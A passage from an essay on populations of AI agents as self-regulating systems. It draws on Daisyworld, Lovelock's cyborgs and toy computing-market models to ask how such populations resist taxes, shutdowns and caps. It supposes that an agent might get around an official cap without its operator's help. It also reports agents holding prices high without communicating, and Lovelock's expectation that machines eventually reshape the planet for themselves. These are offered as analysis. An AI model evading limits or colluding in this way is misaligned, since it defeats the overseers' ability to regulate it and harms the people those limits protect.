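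A population might also pursue a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues give the example of termites, which together build a mound that no single termite could. They knew of no case of advanced AI agents forming such a collective agent, and a steady price or a shared letter wouldn't be enough to show that one had formed.

Lovelock imagined machines regulating the climate deliberately. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that AI would lead to intelligent electronic beings, which he called "cyborgs". He expected them to protect organic life because they would need it to keep the Earth cool, and wrote that "Gaia will keep the peace" (Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*). In an interview with Science Focus, *James Lovelock*, he said the cyborgs would join the project of cooling the planet "in their own interests".

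A common interest in a cool planet wouldn't be enough, because each machine could leave the cooling to others. Cyborgs might solve this by making agreements, which daisies can't do. But if engineers, or the cyborgs themselves, built hardware that tolerated more heat, the machines would have less reason to keep the planet comfortable for people. Lovelock allowed for something like this when he wrote that they would need organic life "initially at least". Discover reports that he expected them eventually to refashion the planet to suit themselves.

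### Correcting a population, and being corrected by it

A large population of AI agents can correct departures from its usual state even when that state is harmful. In the computing example, the price returns to 5 without anyone's help, which gives some support to people who hope such populations will correct their own mistakes. But suppose that each unit of computing also releases warm water into a river. Because the agents hold total use at 500 units, the flow of warm water is also steady, at a level unrelated to what the fish can survive. Operators would cut it only if the damage affected their own costs.

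The opposite fear is that such populations will resist correction. If officials switch off 100 of the 500 agents, the price falls to 4, each remaining agent earns a profit of 1, and operators soon replace the missing ones. This might look like defiance to the officials, although no agent has tried to preserve the population or even noticed the loss.

Taxing computing, by contrast, easily reduces total use. With a tax of 2 per unit, operators stop adding agents when the price before tax reaches 3, and total use falls to 300 units. Ending the subsidy in the earlier example would lower the price from 50 to 5. Unlike the temperature on Daisyworld, this price level is easy to change, because officials only have to alter what operators pay. How strongly a population resists an intervention therefore depends on whether the intervention removes individuals or changes what makes them profitable.

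The blocked-route test gives a more worrying result. Suppose officials limit operators to 300 agents instead of taxing them. The price falls to 3, and each agent makes a profit of 2, so every operator has a reason to look for a way around the limit. One might build agents that do the work of two, and another might move its agents abroad. A capable agent with instructions to make money might find such a route without its operator's help. The population has no goal of its own, but its members, in pursuing their own goals, can push the total back up by a new route, which Daisyworld cannot do.

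The pricing experiment offers some evidence for this. Firms that want to keep prices high usually have to talk to one another. The agents kept prices high with no way to talk, so a rule against communication between them would not have prevented it.

Hammond and colleagues suggest several measures for systems of adaptive agents, including congestion charges, limits on how many agents interact, forced pauses, and rules about when models may update. A congestion charge, like the tax, makes agents bear more of the cost they impose. Rules on timing are meant to keep too many agents from responding at once. In the example where the price swung between 2 and 9.5, operators added or removed 250 agents for each unit of profit or loss. If only a fifth of the operators could act in any one week, the response would fall to 50 agents per unit, and the price would settle at 5.
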